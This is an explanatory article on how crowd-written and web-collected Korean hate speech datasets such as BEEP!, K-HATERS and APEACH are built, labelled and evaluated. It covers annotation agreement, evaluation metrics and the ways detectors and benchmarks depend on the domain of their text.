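# Hate speech datasets written by crowd workers and datasets collected from the web: how each is built and how each depends on its domain

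## Two ways of building a hate speech dataset, and what domain dependence means

Hate speech detection means automatically deciding whether a text attacks people because of who they are. Websites use it to select comments for removal or human review, and researchers use it to estimate how much hate speech is on a platform. Most detectors learn from examples labelled by people, so those examples largely determine what a detector catches.

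Researchers usually collect existing texts and label them. Moon, Cho and Lee (2020) did this with comments from one Korean news site in *BEEP! Korean Corpus of Online News Comments for Toxic Speech Detection*. Less often, researchers ask people to write new texts. Yang, Jang and Cho (2022) paid workers to write Korean sentences from topic prompts for *APEACH*.

### How a detector is made

A hate speech detector is usually a language model with a small addition. Developers first pretrain the language model on a large body of unlabelled text, the pretraining corpus. Models of the widely used BERT type learn to predict words that the training program has hidden, and the program adjusts their internal numbers after each prediction. The pretrained model encodes a good deal about vocabulary and usage, but it has not yet been trained on any hate speech labels.

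Fine-tuning comes next. The developers add an output that gives each text a score for "hateful", run labelled examples through the model, and adjust the model's numbers so that the scores move towards the labels. This step uses far less text than pretraining. One Korean model that Yang and colleagues tested was pretrained on 12 gigabytes of news comments, while the labelled training set held about 8,000 comments. With so few labelled examples, much of a detector's ability to handle slang and misspelling has to come from pretraining, which is why the choice of pretraining corpus comes up so often in this subject.

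A developer can also skip fine-tuning and instruct a general language model to classify a text. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuned detectors performed better than prompted models, but the prompted models it tested were small ones from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Prompting removes the need for labelled training data, but measuring how well the prompted model works still requires a labelled test set, and the texts in that set have to be taken from a particular source.

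### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

People who label examples need a definition of hate speech, but none is generally agreed on. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) quotes the United Nations' working definition, along with the UN's warning that international law has no universally agreed one. Researchers mostly use a definition close to that in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021), which defines it as speech that directly attacks, or promotes hate towards, a group or one of its members because of their actual or perceived identity, such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation.

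Hate speech targets people for their identity, while offensive language is the wider category of rude or profane speech. "You idiot" is offensive, but "People from your country are idiots" is also hate speech under most definitions. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) made this distinction by labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. They did so because people also use slurs when quoting rap lyrics or talking with friends, and a detector that treats every slur as hatred will wrongly flag many of them. Hate speech can also contain no rude words. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) calls this implicit hate speech, and a list of banned terms cannot find it.

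Toxicity is a broad term too, and its best-known definition depends on the effect on readers. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the free scoring service Perspective API, counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that Jigsaw's instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it meets either half of that definition. They also object to the common practice of treating toxicity scores as hate speech scores. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

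The same label can mean different things in different datasets. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) breaks 20 definitions into 14 components. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text and found that 23 reported no definition and 41 used their own. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) notes that some messages labelled as hate speech in one well-known Twitter dataset would not qualify under the definition of Davidson and colleagues. A detector can therefore interpret the text of a new dataset correctly and still score badly, because the annotators defined hate speech differently.

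### Text first, or label first

Suppose someone writes under a news story about parking fines, "Typical Northporters, can't even park a car." Northport is an invented town, and the remark is a mild slur on people from there. The comment gets into a crawled-and-annotated dataset as follows.

1. Researchers choose a source and download its text. The remark arrives with many thousands of others.
2. They select a portion to label. Hateful text is rare, so most projects search where it is likelier, for instance among comments that contain certain words. The remark gets through if "Northporter" is on the list.
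3. Several annotators read it, usually without the surrounding conversation, and each picks a label from the guidelines. Two choose "hateful" and one chooses "offensive".
4. The researchers merge the votes, most often by majority, and the remark enters the dataset as hateful. Had the annotators chosen three different labels, it might well have dropped out.

A crowd-generated dataset runs in the other direction.

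1. Researchers fix a topic and a label before any text exists, say "discrimination by place of origin" and "hateful".
2. They recruit a writer and hand over these instructions, the writing prompt.
3. The writer invents something that fits: "Typical Northporters, can't even park a car." Another writer gets the same topic with the label "not hateful" and produces "Northporters get the blame for every badly parked car, and it's unfair."
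4. Checkers compare each text with its assigned label, a step known as post-labelling, and discard or relabel the misfits.

The same sentence can appear in both datasets with the same label, but on different evidence. The label on a collected comment records how a few annotators interpreted it, while the label on a written one records what the writer intended, and checkers can only accept or reject that label. Annotators typically go wrong by missing irony or lacking the context that would explain a remark, whereas writers may produce a caricature of hatred that nobody would post. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, call synthetic data "inherently non-authentic", but add that realistic conditions and suitable writers can make it resemble real abuse and cover more kinds of it.

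The harmless examples matter as much as the hateful ones. If nearly every collected comment that mentions Northporters is hostile, a detector can score well by treating the town's name as a sign of hate. This is a dataset artifact, a pattern that predicts the label only because of how the data was assembled. Including both hateful and harmless examples on the same topic makes this shortcut harder, but it does nothing to prevent others, such as relying on a few insults that paid writers use repeatedly.

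Collecting text from the web is by far the more common method. Of the 135 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 70 used text from Twitter (now X), 73 used keywords to select texts, and only 10 contained text produced in-house by people or machines.

### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Researchers who collect several labels per text usually report how far the annotators agreed. The raw percentage misleads when one label dominates. Two annotators who each mark 5 texts in 100 as hateful, entirely at random, will still agree about 90.5 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

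α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two annotators agree on 92 texts in 100, the observed disagreement is 0.08 against an expected 0.095, and alpha is only about 0.16. The measure works for any number of annotators and allows for missing labels, so it suits crowdsourced work where each person labels a fraction of the texts. As a rough guide to good practice, Tonneau and colleagues made their annotators repeat a practice round until alpha reached 0.7. A low alpha may result from careless annotators or, just as well, from a question on which careful people disagree.

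Once a dataset has final labels, we can compare a detector's output with them in a confusion table. This example uses invented numbers for 1,000 comments, 100 of them hateful.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hateful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Labelled not hateful | 60 | 840 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are hateful, here 60 ÷ 120 = 0.50. Recall is the share of hateful comments that the detector flags, here 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.55. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector that flags everything in a dataset where hate is rare has a low F1.

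Accuracy for the same table is 90 per cent, but a detector that never flags anything would also reach 90 per cent. High overall scores in published results can also hide poor performance on hate speech. Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90, but precision and recall for the hate class were 0.44 and 0.61, giving an F1 of about 0.51.

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes. The "not hateful" class in the table has an F1 of 0.94, so macro F1 is about 0.74. Because every class counts equally, poor performance on the rare class lowers macro F1 substantially, but a strong score on the easy class still raises the average. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) complains that many researchers rank systems by macro F1 without explaining what they want from it. A score labelled only "F1" could be the hateful class's 0.55 or the macro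 average of 0.74 for the same detector.

Precision and recall also depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. Average precision doesn't require a threshold. It is the area under the curve that shows how precision changes as recall rises from 0 to 1, with all texts ranked by score. If two of four comments are hateful and they rank first and third, precision is 1 at the first rank and 2/3 at the third, and average precision is the mean of the two, 0.83. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful texts in the data, so 0.10 is far below chance on a balanced test set but well above chance where one text in a hundred is hateful.

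The share of hateful texts in the test set also has a large effect on F1. The detector in the table flags 60 per cent of hateful comments and about 7 per cent of harmless ones. If both rates stay fixed, its F1 is 0.72 on a test set that is half hateful and 0.15 on one that is 1 per cent hateful. Vidgen and Derczynski give the example of a dataset that is 70 per cent hate speech, where flagging everything yields 70 per cent precision and full recall, for an F1 of 0.82. The 63 datasets in their review averaged 36.7 per cent abusive content, whereas the figure for ordinary online talk is probably under 1 per cent.

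### What counts as a domain

A domain is roughly the kind of setting a text comes from, but the term has no more precise agreed definition. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (Plank, 2016) describes it as overloaded, and *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020) reports that researchers still used it loosely for topic, style, genre or register. For hate speech, it helps to separate four things.

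- Platform: the site, with its users, rules and technical limits. Twitter long capped ordinary posts at 280 characters. Mainstream sites delete open threats, while sites such as Gab tolerate them, so the two supply different hatred to anyone who collects from them.
- Topic: what people are talking about and whom they attack. Comments on celebrity news and comments on migration will contain different targets.
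- Style: how people put it. "Typical Northporters, can't even park a car" could also appear as "One has to say that residents of Northport seldom make careful drivers." The prejudice is the same and hardly a word is.
- Period: when people wrote it. New insults appear and old ones lose their sting, and a collection made in the week of one big event will be full of that event.

These vary independently, so you can't learn much about a domain from the platform's name alone. Plank took a program trained on *Wall Street Journal* text to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, and ran it on two samples of tweets. It labelled 92 per cent of the words correctly in one sample and 67 per cent in the other, which had nearly twice the rate of words that never occurred in the training data.

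Crowd-generated text also has a domain. Its topics come from the prompts, and its style is that of people paid to write a sentence or two of hate speech.

### Two kinds of domain dependence

The more familiar kind of domain dependence is in the detector, which learns from one domain and then does worse on text from another. Researchers measure this with a cross-dataset test: they train a detector on one dataset and score it on a different one. In one such comparison of four datasets that Yin and Zubiaga review, fine-tuned BERT detectors lost between 2 and 30 points of macro F1 (on a scale of 100) when tested on a dataset they weren't trained on. Those experiments are from 2019 and the models are old, but the design is still standard.

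Unfamiliar language is only one possible cause of such a fall. The second dataset may also define hate speech differently or contain a different share of it, and the arithmetic above shows how much the share alone can change the score. Errors in the original evaluation can also inflate the first score, as Yin and Zubiaga describe for two leading systems. A cross-dataset test measures the combined effect of these causes, so finding how much of the fall is due to the domain requires a comparison that holds some of the other causes fixed.

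The other kind of domain dependence concerns the benchmark, the test set that researchers use to rank models. Suppose one language model is pretrained on comments from a news site and another on encyclopedia articles, and both are then fine-tuned on the same labelled comments from that site and tested on further ones. The first model has an advantage because its pretraining corpus contained the site's abbreviations and running jokes, and perhaps some of the test comments. It may score higher without being any better at recognising hatred in a school chat or a formal letter. Yang and colleagues raised this worry about BEEP!, and it was a main reason for writing new sentences instead of collecting them.

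The two problems can occur separately. If every detector loses ten points on text from elsewhere, all of them are domain-dependent, but their ranking on the benchmark still holds. Two detectors can also swap places on that text while their average score stays the same, in which case the benchmark's ranking was local but the average doesn't show it. A news site that wants to moderate its own comments should still prefer the model that does best on news comments, even if that model had a head start. A local ranking misleads only when someone applies it to hate speech detection in general.

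Two models can swap ranks from one domain to another by chance, so a swap alone does not show that their ranking depends on the domain. On a test set of 500 texts, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, and the gaps between competing language models are often smaller than that.

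## BEEP!: comments collected from one Korean news site and labelled

BEEP! was the first Korean dataset of comments labelled by hand for hate speech. Its text comes from the entertainment section of Naver, South Korea's largest news portal, where readers commented under articles about singers, actors and television shows. They wrote without prompting from researchers and chose their own topics and wording. The site showed only a masked user ID beside each comment. The researchers' rules for keeping and discarding comments shaped the dataset as much as the readers' choices did.

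### From ten million comments to ten thousand

Moon and colleagues downloaded the 10,403,368 comments on 23,700 of the section's most-viewed articles from January 2018 to February 2020, then cut them to 10,000 in several steps. *How Does the Hate Speech Corpus Concern Sociolinguistic Discussions?* (Cho and Moon, 2021) describes the procedure more fully.

BEEP! first sampled two articles from each day's top 30, or 1,580 in all. Without daily sampling, a few weeks of scandal could have supplied much of the dataset. But every sampled article was among the most read of its day, so the comments are mostly about people who were already famous.

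From each article they kept the 20 comments with the highest Wilson score on downvotes. Readers could vote a comment up or down, and ranking by the plain share of downvotes would put a comment with three downvotes and no upvotes above one with 80 downvotes out of 100 votes, although three votes are very little evidence. The Wilson score, in the form usual for ranking, is the lower end of a confidence interval for that share:

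score = (p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of downvotes, n is the number of votes, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The comment with three votes scores 0.44 and the one with 100 votes scores 0.71, so comments rank higher when they have many votes and most are downvotes.

Selecting comments by downvotes probably shaped BEEP! more than any other step. It left at most 31,600 comments and presumably raised the share of hostile ones. But readers also downvote opinions they disagree with, such as praise for an unpopular actor, and upvote insults they enjoy, so an attack on a celebrity whom most commenters despised could easily have missed the top 20. Cho and Moon hesitate to draw conclusions about entertainment news from the share of toxic comments in BEEP!, because they had selected by downvotes.

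Three smaller filters followed. Removing duplicates got rid of pasted slogans and spam. Removing single-token comments (roughly, one word) got rid of bare insults, which are hard to judge without context. Removing comments over 100 characters excluded longer arguments that might mix several opinions. The researchers then drew 10,000 of the remaining comments at random.

Moon and colleagues also released an unlabelled collection for pretraining language models, consisting of the top 100 comments from every article under the same ranking. Ban (2021), in *A Survey on Awesome Korean NLP Datasets*, counts 2,033,893 comments in it. A model pretrained on this collection has the kind of advantage on BEEP! that worried Yang and colleagues.

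### What the labels mean

Three researchers read about 1,000 comments together and wrote the annotation guidelines from what they found. They used another 1,000 as a trial for workers on a Korean crowdsourcing platform, then had eight selected workers label the remaining 8,000. BEEP! had 32 annotators in total, but most of its labels come from those eight. Three annotators labelled each comment, and the majority decided its label.

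The annotators saw each comment without further context and judged whether it contained gender bias, some other social bias or none, and whether it was hateful, offensive or neither. "Hate" covered explicit hatred of a person or group because of an attribute such as sex, age, appearance or national origin. It also covered severe insults to anyone, whatever the reason. "Offensive" covered sarcasm, rudeness and implicit attacks.

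A vicious remark about a singer's voice could therefore count as hate in BEEP!, though not under the identity-based definition that most researchers use. The published distribution suggests that this difference matters a good deal (the shares sum to slightly less than 100% because of small discrepancies in the original).

| Share of comments (%) | Hate | Offensive | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
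| Gender bias | 10.2 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 15.7 |
| Other bias | 7.5 | 8.9 | 1.7 | 18.2 |
| No bias | 7.5 | 19.1 | 39.1 | 65.7 |
| Total | 25.1 | 32.7 | 41.8 | 100 |

Three in ten of the comments labelled "hate" contain no social bias, so a detector that does well on this label is partly detecting severe insults.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.496 for the hate question and 0.492 for the bias question, well below the rough guide of 0.7. It was about 0.77 for the narrower question of whether a comment contained gender bias. Cho and Moon calculated agreement after an extra round of adjudication on the most divided comments, so it may have been lower at first. The researchers then dropped 659 comments that annotators had skipped or could not agree on, leaving 9,341. The test set therefore lacks some of the hardest cases. It has 974 comments, so an accuracy of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about three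 points.

The bias in the comments is concentrated on gender partly because entertainment articles seldom raise politics or religion, and commenters often treat a celebrity as a representative of women, men or gay people. The guidelines added to this by counting a comment with both gender bias and another bias only as gender bias. Cho and Moon also write that they directly or indirectly recommended intolerance of gender-related content. In the table, 65 per cent of comments with gender bias are also "hate", against 41 per cent of those with another bias, and some of that difference must come from the guidelines.

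A detector trained on such data can learn to associate words for women with prejudice, because these comments often contain both together. This association is a dataset artifact. One small neural network that Moon and colleagues trained labelled the comment "I think she is the prettiest among all the celebs" as biased, which they attributed to the female pronouns. The same network missed a sneer at a gay man.

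### Why the comment sections closed

In October 2019 the singer Sulli, who had spoken out against online bullying, died at 25. Kakao, which runs the portal Daum, announced that month that it would close comments on entertainment news. Its officials said the insults had reached a level that harmed public health, according to The Jakarta Post's *South Korean portal to disable entertainment comments after death of K-pop star* (2019). Another singer, Goo Hara, died that November, and many people attributed both deaths to online abuse.

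Naver announced in February 2020 that it would close its own entertainment comments by March. The company said its technical measures had not been enough to protect celebrities (Soompi, *Naver Announces Suspension Of Comments Section On Entertainment Articles*). Nate followed in July, after which none of the three major Korean portals had entertainment comments (Lee, *Nate Entertainment News Comments End*).

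BEEP!'s collection period ended on 29 February 2020, just before Naver's deadline, and nobody can now collect new comments from the same place. The abuse seems to have moved to other platforms. In *Portal's 'Clean Declaration'... Have Malicious Commenters Really Disappeared?*, Lee reported that abusive commenters were turning up on Instagram and YouTube. Every present-day use of BEEP! therefore involves a change of domain. Researchers still test on it. *KOMBO* (2026), which proposes a new way of representing Korean characters in language models, uses BEEP! with the "hate" and "offensive" labels merged into one.

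### Later datasets with wider sources

In *K-HATERS*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) also used comments from Naver, but from the politics, society and world news sections. Their dataset has 192,158 comments, nearly all from July and August 2021, with a small share taken from BEEP!. They drew half of the new comments at random. To include enough hate, they drew the other half from comments that a detector trained on BEEP! had scored 0.5 or higher. Finding rare material this way takes little effort, but it favours hostility that resembles abuse of celebrities, so other kinds had to come mainly from the random half.

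The new sections changed which groups the comments targeted. About 18 per cent of K-HATERS comments are offensive towards a political group and 9 per cent towards a race or place of origin, but only 2 per cent towards a gender. In BEEP!, 16 per cent of comments had gender bias. The annotators of the two datasets answered different questions, but the wording alone probably does not explain so large a gap.

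Park and colleagues also ran a cross-dataset test. They trained detectors on equal-sized samples from three earlier Korean datasets and tested them on K-HATERS, with these results:

- KoLD, from YouTube and Naver news comments: macro F1 of 0.631, close to that of a detector trained on K-HATERS itself.
- BEEP!: 0.528.
- K-MHaS, from Naver news comments: 0.461.

Sharing a portal with the test set evidently did not guarantee a good score.

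The BEEP! detector typically erred by labelling offensive comments as hate. K-HATERS reserves "hate" for attacks on protected groups and counts attacks on individuals as offensive, whereas BEEP! labels severe insults to individuals as hate. A detector that applied BEEP!'s definition perfectly would therefore make this error, so the low score is at least partly due to the differing definitions rather than unfamiliar language. However, K-HATERS contains BEEP! comments, so the detector had probably been trained on a few hundred of the 10,000 test comments, which, if anything, raised its score.

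A third influence on collected text is the portal's own moderation. Park and colleagues suspect that it limited the number of clearly toxic comments in their sample. Naver has since tightened its moderation, and from April 2026 it closes comments on any article where its AI filter, Cleanbot, finds too many malicious ones, according to Asia Economy's *Naver to Block Comment Sections on News with Excessive Malicious Comments* (2026). A detector trained on Naver comments collected today therefore learns from text that Cleanbot has already filtered.

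Kang, Kwon and colleagues (2022), in *Korean Online Hate Speech Dataset for Multilabel Classification*, criticised BEEP! for its focus on celebrities and cultural events, and collected 24,000 comments from Naver and Daum news and from four forums with very different users. Ilbe, for instance, is popular with the far right, while Womad is a radical feminist forum known for ridiculing men. For the news comments, they chose articles whose titles contained at least one of 48 keywords, such as "feminism", "Muslim" or "Yemeni refugees". The annotators were social scientists with at least a master's degree, and their alpha was 0.713. That is much higher than in BEEP!, but the labels also differ (seven target groups plus three general categories), so expertise may not be the only reason.

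Selecting articles by group names had a predictable cost. The first detector trained on these comments tended to treat any mention of certain groups as hateful, and it gave "That guy is Chinese" a score of 0.867 for racial hate. Kang and colleagues responded by adding text that nobody had posted as a comment:

- 2,200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia
- 7,100 neutral sentences generated by rules
- 1,700 sentences produced with a detector in the loop and then labelled by people

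After retraining, the score for the Chinese example fell to 0.196. The score for "You're going to kill all Muslims?" fell only from 0.835 to 0.761, so the detector had not simply started scoring everything low. The main ranking measure, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.892 to 0.919. If the added sentences also went into the test split, some of that gain came from easier test material.

Almost a third of the final 35,000 texts are not collected comments, so the dataset is a hybrid. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of hostility in Naver news comments, also added neutral sentences for the same reason when it trained its detector on the Korean UnSmile dataset, the public release of Kang and colleagues' comments.

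### Detectors from five datasets on comments from 2024

These collections are getting old, but researchers still use them as benchmarks. *AEGIS* (2026), for example, uses K-HATERS comments for its Korean tests. In *From Ground Trust to Truth*, Yu, Yun and colleagues (2025) examined how detectors trained on older data classify newer text. They collected 9.28 million comments on Naver's political news from 2024 and trained one detector on each of five datasets: K-HATERS, KoLD, K-MHaS, UnSmile and KODOLI, which comes from online communities. The newest text in any of these datasets dates from March 2022.

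The best detectors had F1 scores between 78 and 90 out of 100 on test sets from their own datasets. On the 2024 comments, they often disagreed about whether a comment was offensive, with an alpha of only 0.276. This disagreement is the most solid result in the study because measuring it does not depend on anyone's view of the correct answers. It can't be attributed to domain alone, though, because the five datasets also differ in what their annotators counted as offensive. For instance, K-MHaS labels comments only as hate speech or not, so a detector trained on it may not flag comments that are merely rude.

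Measuring accuracy was harder because the new comments had no labels. Yu and colleagues compared three methods: a majority vote of the five older detectors, a vote of three language models under five different prompts, and a debate in which a language model argued both sides before giving a verdict. They took the majority of the three methods as the correct answer. The prompted models had an F1 of 92 against those answers, the debate 85 and the detectors 77. But two of the three methods used language models, so this standard favours answers that language models tend to agree on.

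A small check with human labels reversed the order. Five university graduates labelled 120 of the comments, and against their majority decision the older detectors had an F1 of 66, the prompted models 54 and the debate 50. With so few comments, the margin of error on the older detectors' accuracy is more than eight points either way, and the language models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. The check is therefore weak evidence that older labelled data beats prompting, and it provides little evidence about current models. It is strong evidence against the automatic standard, by which the prompted models had scored 96 on the same 120 comments.

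## APEACH: hate speech written by paid workers from topic prompts

APEACH is a set of 3,770 Korean sentences that paid workers wrote in 2021 for testing hate speech detectors. Of these, 1,922 are hateful and 1,848 are not. Won Ik Cho, who had helped build BEEP!, made it with Kichang Yang and Wonjun Jang of Kakao. The project began in 2018 in two student research societies at Soongsil University, and the three published the result in December 2022. The name, taken from the initials of words in the paper's full title, refers to both the dataset and the method of collecting it.

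### Four complaints about collected text

Yang and colleagues had four objections to building datasets from web comments. One is that researchers may not have the legal right to republish the comments, which may also contain personal information.

They also objected that text from one source covers few topics. BEEP!, for example, is made up of comments on celebrity news, so it covers gender heavily but few other subjects. They had a related complaint that comments from a single site share a style, so a detector can do well on them while missing prejudice that people express in other ways.

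The fourth complaint was that test sets overlapped with pretraining corpora. This mattered especially in Korean because BEEP! was the usual test for new language models.

Collecting text from many different sites would have widened the range of topics and styles, but the researchers rejected this as too expensive. It also would not have solved the overlap problem, because any public text may already be in a pretraining corpus. Newly written sentences avoid this problem until somebody publishes them.

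APEACH also argued that its method spares annotators the distress of reading other people's abuse. This is less convincing, because three people read each sentence after it was written, the same number that labelled each BEEP! comment, and workers also had to invent the hateful sentences.

### Ten topics and an assigned label

Workers wrote each sentence on one of ten topics, which they picked from a drop-down menu. The researchers adapted the topics from the code of conduct of PyCon Korea, a conference for users of the Python programming language:

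- gender stereotypes
- sexual orientation or identity
- age, social status or experience
- nationality or ethnicity
- race
- place of origin or residence
- appearance
- illness or disability
- eating habits
- education or field of study

A code of conduct treats even fairly mild remarks as offensive, because it is meant to keep strangers comfortable with each other for a few days. A later version of the code, on PyCon Korea's *Community* page, warns against telling people to eat meat for their health and against asking whether someone only finished high school. Few definitions of hate speech would cover the remark about meat. A worker who chose "eating habits" could write something much nastier, but the list allows milder material into the hateful half than the identity-based definition would.

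The ten topics also leave out religion and politics. The later code forbids insulting people over either, and the earlier version apparently covered both, since Yang and colleagues mention them among the criteria they took from it for a list of abusive words. APEACH covers many more targets than BEEP!, but it is a poor guide to how well a detector will work on comments under political news.

The menu listed the topics in a new random order for each sentence, because people tend to choose whatever is at the top. Workers could still avoid subjects they found awkward.

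The researchers assigned workers a label for each sentence, hateful or non-hateful, and required non-hateful sentences to stay on the same topic. Their example of a non-hateful sentence about race expresses hatred of people who demean the Black Lives Matter movement. It conveys strong emotion about a racial subject but doesn't attack anyone for their race.

A detector that treats the name of a group as a sign of hate will wrongly flag many sentences like this. A detector also cannot use length to separate hateful sentences from harmless ones, because the two have similar length distributions.

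Other shortcuts may remain. Workers asked to write something harmless about discrimination may write that discrimination is wrong. If many did so, a classifier could recognize the non-hateful half by its words of disapproval. Yang and colleagues did not examine which words predict the label, so it is hard to say how serious this problem is.

Workers received no instructions about style, and their sentences vary. Some resemble abusive online comments, with abbreviated swearing. Others are polite in tone, such as one claiming that women should naturally take more care of children and housework than men. BEEP!, a collection of heavily downvoted comments, contains little polite hate speech.

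### The classifier and the feedback button

After a worker entered a sentence, a simple classifier predicted whether it was hate speech. To build this classifier, the researchers gathered about 500,000 sentences from a student forum and from news comments. They compiled a list of about 200 abusive terms, leaving out swear words that people use as exclamations, and automatically labelled every sentence containing a listed term as hateful. They then fine-tuned a small Korean language model on these labels.

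The worker saw the guess and clicked either "correctly predicted" or "mispredicted". The system stored the guess as the sentence's label if the worker agreed with it and the opposite label otherwise. It then removed the sentence if the stored label differed from the assigned one. There are four possible outcomes for a worker assigned "hateful".

| Classifier's guess | Worker's click | Stored label | Outcome |
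|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Correctly predicted | Hateful | Kept |
| Hateful | Mispredicted | Not hateful | Removed |
| Not hateful | Correctly predicted | Not hateful | Removed |
| Not hateful | Mispredicted | Hateful | Kept |

Suppose the worker writes "Typical Northporters, can't even park a car." The sentence contains no abusive term, so the classifier probably guesses "not hateful". An attentive worker clicks "mispredicted", and the sentence stays. If the worker clicks "correctly predicted" instead, that contradicts the assignment to write something hateful, so the sentence is removed.

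The classifier therefore does not affect the label of any sentence that survives. The procedure checks whether workers remember what they were supposed to write, and it works only because the classifier often guesses wrong. If it always guessed right, a worker who wrote to the assignment but clicked "correctly predicted" every time without looking would never be caught. The classifier's F1 on the finished dataset was only 0.59, whereas calling every sentence hateful would give 0.68 for the hateful class.

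The check may have made the dataset easier to classify if enough workers clicked carelessly. When a worker always clicks "correctly predicted", the system keeps only the sentences that the classifier got right, which tend to be hateful sentences with obvious abuse and harmless ones without it. Yang and colleagues do not report how many sentences the check removed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

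Nobody asked the workers to fool the classifier, so this was not adversarial collection.

### Paying writers without knowing who they are

The researchers first tried an open web page where anyone could enter sentences and see the classifier's predictions. This pilot failed because much of the text was poor quality, some had licence problems, and some contained information that could identify people.

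Paying workers was the natural way to get more careful work, but it required someone to know who they were. Yang and colleagues suspected that people would be reluctant to put their names to hateful sentences, even invented ones, for fear of looking like bigots.

The researchers solved this by using the crowdsourcing platform DeepNatural AI as an intermediary. The platform managed the workers' profiles and payments, so the researchers received the sentences without learning who had written them. They also told workers to leave out any personal information. An institutional review board, which checks research on people for ethical problems, approved the arrangement.

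The workers were anonymous to the researchers but not to the platform. A re-uploaded copy of the data from Yang and colleagues has columns for each writer's age and gender, which would be useful for studying how different people write hate speech. But there were so few workers that some combinations of age and gender may belong to only one person. Anyone could then group that person's sentences together, though without knowing their name.

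It is not clear that anonymity made people write more freely, because no group wrote under their own names for comparison. Contributors to the failed pilot did not have to identify themselves either, but they were unpaid and unscreened, so the pilot's failure is better evidence for paying and screening writers than for hiding their identities.

### Screening, limits and pay

Each applicant wrote ten trial sentences. The researchers turned away people whose sentences often failed to match the assigned label, and also checked for single-character entries and examples copied from the guidelines. They admitted 154 of 230 applicants.

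Each admitted worker could write at most 40 sentences, so that a few prolific people would not set the style of the whole dataset. The main session produced 3,002 sentences that reached the final check, so at least 76 people contributed. If all 154 workers took part, they averaged about 20 of these sentences each.

Workers were paid about $0.20 per sentence, so one who reached the limit earned about $8, and the sentences from the main session cost roughly $600 before any platform fees. This is cheap enough for researchers working on languages with few labelled datasets. But a flat rate pays best per hour for short, obvious sentences, and APEACH had only the screening and the final check to counter this incentive.

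### What the checkers rejected

Three task managers then read each remaining sentence and rejected it only if all three thought it did not fit its assigned label. The task managers also wrote the APEACH paper, according to the survey *Open Korean Corpora* (Cho, Moon and Song, 2020; third edition, June 2026). The finished dataset includes accepted sentences from both the trial and the main session.

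| Session and assigned label | Accepted | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, hateful | 478 | 52 | 9.8% |
| Trial, not hateful | 453 | 38 | 7.7% |
| Main, hateful | 1,499 | 1 | 0.07% |
| Main, not hateful | 1,386 | 116 | 7.7% |

In the main session, the checkers rejected 1 of 1,500 hateful sentences and 116 of 1,502 non-hateful ones, a gap too large to be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that a harmless sentence on a sensitive topic is harder to write than a hateful one. The writer has to mention race or disability without demeaning anyone, and people disagree about what counts as demeaning. "Northporters can't drive, but they're lovely people" might seem friendly to its author and prejudiced to all three checkers. Yang and colleagues attribute the questionable sentences to the workers' differing ethical standards.

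In the trial session, sentences with the two labels failed at similar rates (the difference between 9.8 and 7.7 per cent could be due to chance). After the weaker applicants had gone, almost no hateful sentences failed, while the rate for non-hateful ones was unchanged. Selection and practice apparently made the workers reliable at writing recognisable hate speech but no better at writing recognisably harmless sentences.

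Some of the gap could also come from the checkers, who knew each sentence's assigned label when they judged it. By the standard of a conference code of conduct, a mild sneer is easy to accept as hateful, and a hint of prejudice is enough to disqualify a sentence meant to be harmless. Having outsiders label the sentences without seeing the assigned labels would show how much this matters.

The rejection rates are also minimum estimates of how many sentences did not fit, because a sentence stayed in even if two of the three checkers objected to it. The researchers published no measure of agreement such as Krippendorff's alpha. Most of the remaining doubtful cases are probably in the non-hateful half, where a detector that flags a mildly prejudiced sentence will lose points even though many people would defend its answer.

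### Counts that do not add up

The table lists 3,816 accepted sentences, 46 more than the released dataset contains. The number of hateful sentences fell from 1,977 to 1,922, but the number of non-hateful ones rose from 1,839 to 1,848. Removing duplicates could explain the fall but not the rise, so at least nine of the released non-hateful sentences must have come from outside the accepted non-hateful ones. The researchers may have relabelled some hateful sentences or restored some rejected ones, but they describe neither step.

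The gap is larger in the trial session, where the 154 admitted workers alone should have written 1,540 sentences but the checkers' table has only 1,021. The feedback check may have removed the rest before the checkers saw them. If so, it removed at least a third of the sentences, and its possible bias towards easy examples deserves more attention than it has received.

The mismatch in the final counts is much less serious. It involves under 2 per cent of the dataset, so it cannot change a detector's accuracy by more than a point or two, though that could still matter when two language models are nearly tied.

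### Later uses

Yang and colleagues released APEACH as a single test file. Its Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy, alter or sell the data, provided they credit the source and apply the same terms to any adapted version they publish. The legal complaint about collected text does not apply to APEACH, because workers wrote its sentences for the project.

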